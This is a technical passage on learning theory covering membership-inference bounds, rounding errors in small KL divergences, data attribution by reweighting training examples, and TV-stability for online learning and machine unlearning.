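For the language models of Hayes and colleagues, the AUC sets a minimum for the CMI bound when we compute it from the weights. The AUC is the probability of correctly picking out the member of a pair. For the model with 85 million parameters, it is 69.9 per cent, which requires at least 0.081 nats per pair, so the CMI bound cannot be below 0.40. The minimum is 0.61 for the model trained for ten passes and 0.09 for the lowest AUC, 0.547. A more accurate estimate of CMI could not lower these values, but computing the information from predictions or losses might.

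### Rounding errors in small KL divergences

When two output distributions are nearly equal, the computed KL divergence may be mostly rounding error. If the distributions differ by a relative amount δ, their KL divergence is typically of order δ², but the usual formulas compute it by adding and subtracting much larger terms, often close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the relative rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a KL divergence of that size or smaller cannot be reliably distinguished from rounding error.

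*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For two exponential distributions with rates 1 and 1.0001, the true KL is 5 × 10⁻⁹, but PyTorch returns exactly 0. Across common families of distributions, more than 85 per cent of 32-bit results were off by at least 1 per cent when the true KL was near 10⁻⁷. At smaller values, about 30 per cent were negative. With 16-bit numbers, the same errors begin when the true KL is near 10⁻³.

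The Langevin example falls in this range. Replacing one training example shifted the next weights by 0.0004 standard deviations, which is a KL of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per step. PyTorch's formula for normal distributions adds the square of the shift to 1 and then subtracts 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding changes the result to 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the total over 50,000 steps is 0.003 instead of 0.004. If the shift were half as large, the result would round to 0 at every step, and the total would be 0 for a run of any length. The formula δ²/(2s²) avoids this rounding error, but it applies only when the variances are equal.

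Comparing predictions is just as error-prone. Yang and colleagues computed the KL divergence between a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two copies whose weights they had rounded to 8 bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, the standard function underestimated the average KL by 19 per cent for one copy and 4 per cent for the other, and it gave negative values for 30 and 12 per cent of tokens. Correcting the function did not help much, because its input probabilities were already rounded. They got accurate values by starting from the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Someone comparing a model with a retrained copy that differs only slightly would have the same problem.

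Higher precision alone does not reliably fix the problem. It still left between 7 and 51 per cent of the 32-bit results significantly wrong in 22 of the 23 configurations that Yang and colleagues tested. Rewriting the formulas as sums of non-negative terms removed more than 97 per cent of the significant errors without extra precision. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) explains such a rewriting for predictions. The usual sum has positive and negative terms pᵢ(ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ) that nearly cancel. Adding qᵢ − pᵢ to each term makes every term non-negative and leaves the total unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Amos's version can still fail when the distributions are far apart, or when subtracting the logits rounds their difference away.

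Because of rounding error, a measured KL of 0 shows only that the true KL is small. In 16-bit arithmetic, the true KL could be about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which by Pinsker's inequality allows a TV of up to 0.016. In 32-bit arithmetic, the TV could be up to 0.0002. These errors hardly matter for a single comparison, but they can distort a sum over many steps or a ranking of examples by their influence. Replacing negative KL estimates with zero, as is commonly recommended, makes averages less accurate because it removes negative errors but keeps positive ones.

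Rounding error can also be mistaken for sensitivity. Yang and colleagues trained exact copies of small networks to match the originals, with KL as the only loss. The copies should not have changed, but all of them did. In the worst setting, with 16-bit numbers and Adam, the copy's top prediction differed from the original's on 97 per cent of inputs after 300 steps. When the loss was computed from logits with the corrected formula, no weights changed.

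### Reweighting the training examples

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so some researchers try to predict its result. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) multiplies the loss on each training example by an importance weight vᵢ, which is 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is absent. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so any measurement f on the trained model, such as its loss on one test image, depends only on the importance weights. To a first approximation, removing example i changes f by −∂f/∂vᵢ. The REPLAY algorithm computes this derivative exactly by working backwards through the whole training run.

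Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training data and compared the losses their method predicted with the losses of models retrained without that data. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma 2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing.

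The method works only if training responds smoothly to the importance weights, so that doubling a small change in vᵢ roughly doubles the change in f. With many standard training routines, the results jump around as vᵢ varies, and no simple formula can predict them. Ilyas and Engstrom report that one can often construct a smooth counterpart of such a routine, sometimes with only slight changes. For example, Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The slope of a square root is infinite at zero, so a parameter that has received almost no gradient can change sharply in response to a tiny change in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom's version of Adam limits the slope by adding a small constant under the square root.

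This kind of smoothness differs from algorithmic smoothness, since f can vary with the data in a perfectly regular way and still change a lot. But the derivatives do measure sensitivity. The derivative of a training example's loss with respect to its own importance weight predicts how much that loss would rise if the example were absent, and the average of these predictions estimates the generalisation gap. Each loss requires its own pass backwards through training, so in practice one would average over a sample of the examples. The high correlations are for removing 1 per cent of the data, so predictions for single examples could be less accurate.

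### When TV itself is the goal

In some applications, TV matters for its own sake and not as a step towards a bound on the gap. Dong and Yoshida (2023), in *A Batch-to-Online Transformation under Random-Order Model*, use the *average sensitivity* of an algorithm, which Varma and Yoshida had introduced for problems on graphs. It is at most β(n) if, for every dataset X of n examples,

(1/n) Σ TV(A(X), A(X without example i)) ≤ β(n)

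This averages over the deleted example but takes the worst case over datasets, so it requires no assumption about D.

Dong and Yoshida apply it to online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and the learner must choose a model before seeing the next one. An opponent may pick the examples, but they arrive in random order. The learner retrains on all the examples so far. Because the order is random, the newest example is no different from one deleted at random from the data. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on it is therefore at most 2β(t) above the average loss on the t earlier ones. If the training algorithm always finds the best model for its data, the expected total loss is at most 1 + 2Σβ(t) above that of the best single model in hindsight. With β(t) = 5/t and 10,000 examples, this excess is about 99, or 0.01 per example.

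The sum Σβ(t) also limits how often the model has to change. If a learner couples each new model with the previous one as well as possible, the model changes only about 49 times in the 10,000 rounds.

To make average sensitivity small, Dong and Yoshida train on a random subset of m examples, picking influential examples more often and giving them less weight to compensate. Deleting any example slightly changes all the sampling probabilities. If the weights depended exactly on these probabilities, the subsets drawn with and without the deleted example would almost never have matching weights, and TV would be close to 1. The algorithm therefore perturbs each weight at random, so that the weights possible in the two cases overlap. For a fixed accuracy, the average sensitivity is then of order m/n.

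The other application is unlearning. When people ask a company to delete their data, it may want a model that is distributed exactly as if those data had never been in the training set. Retraining after every request would achieve this but is expensive. In 2021 Ullah and co-authors proposed using TV-stability to avoid most of the retraining. Let P be the distribution of the trained model when the example is in the training set, and Q the distribution when it is not. The company keeps its current model w with probability min(1, Q(w)/P(w)), and otherwise draws a new one from the part of Q that exceeds P. The resulting model has exactly the distribution Q, and the probability of having to draw a new one is TV(P, Q). If TV(P, Q) is 0.01, an average of one request in 100 needs retraining.

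The procedure is easy to carry out for a learner that trains on 100 randomly chosen examples out of 10,000. If the deleted example was not among the 100, the company keeps the model. If it was, the company replaces that example with another random one and retrains. Every deletion therefore has a 1 per cent chance of requiring retraining. For other learners, the average sensitivity gives the expected amount of retraining if requests come from random people. If the most unusual people are the most likely to request deletion, worst-case TV is the safer estimate.

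In general, the company has to calculate Q(w)/P(w). If training adds noise at every step, the company can record the run and calculate the ratio for the whole history from normal densities, although the TV distance between histories can be larger than that between the final models. For a network trained with ordinary SGD or Adam, nobody knows how to calculate the ratio. A membership test can't replace this calculation, because failing to find the deleted example does not show that P and Q are close.
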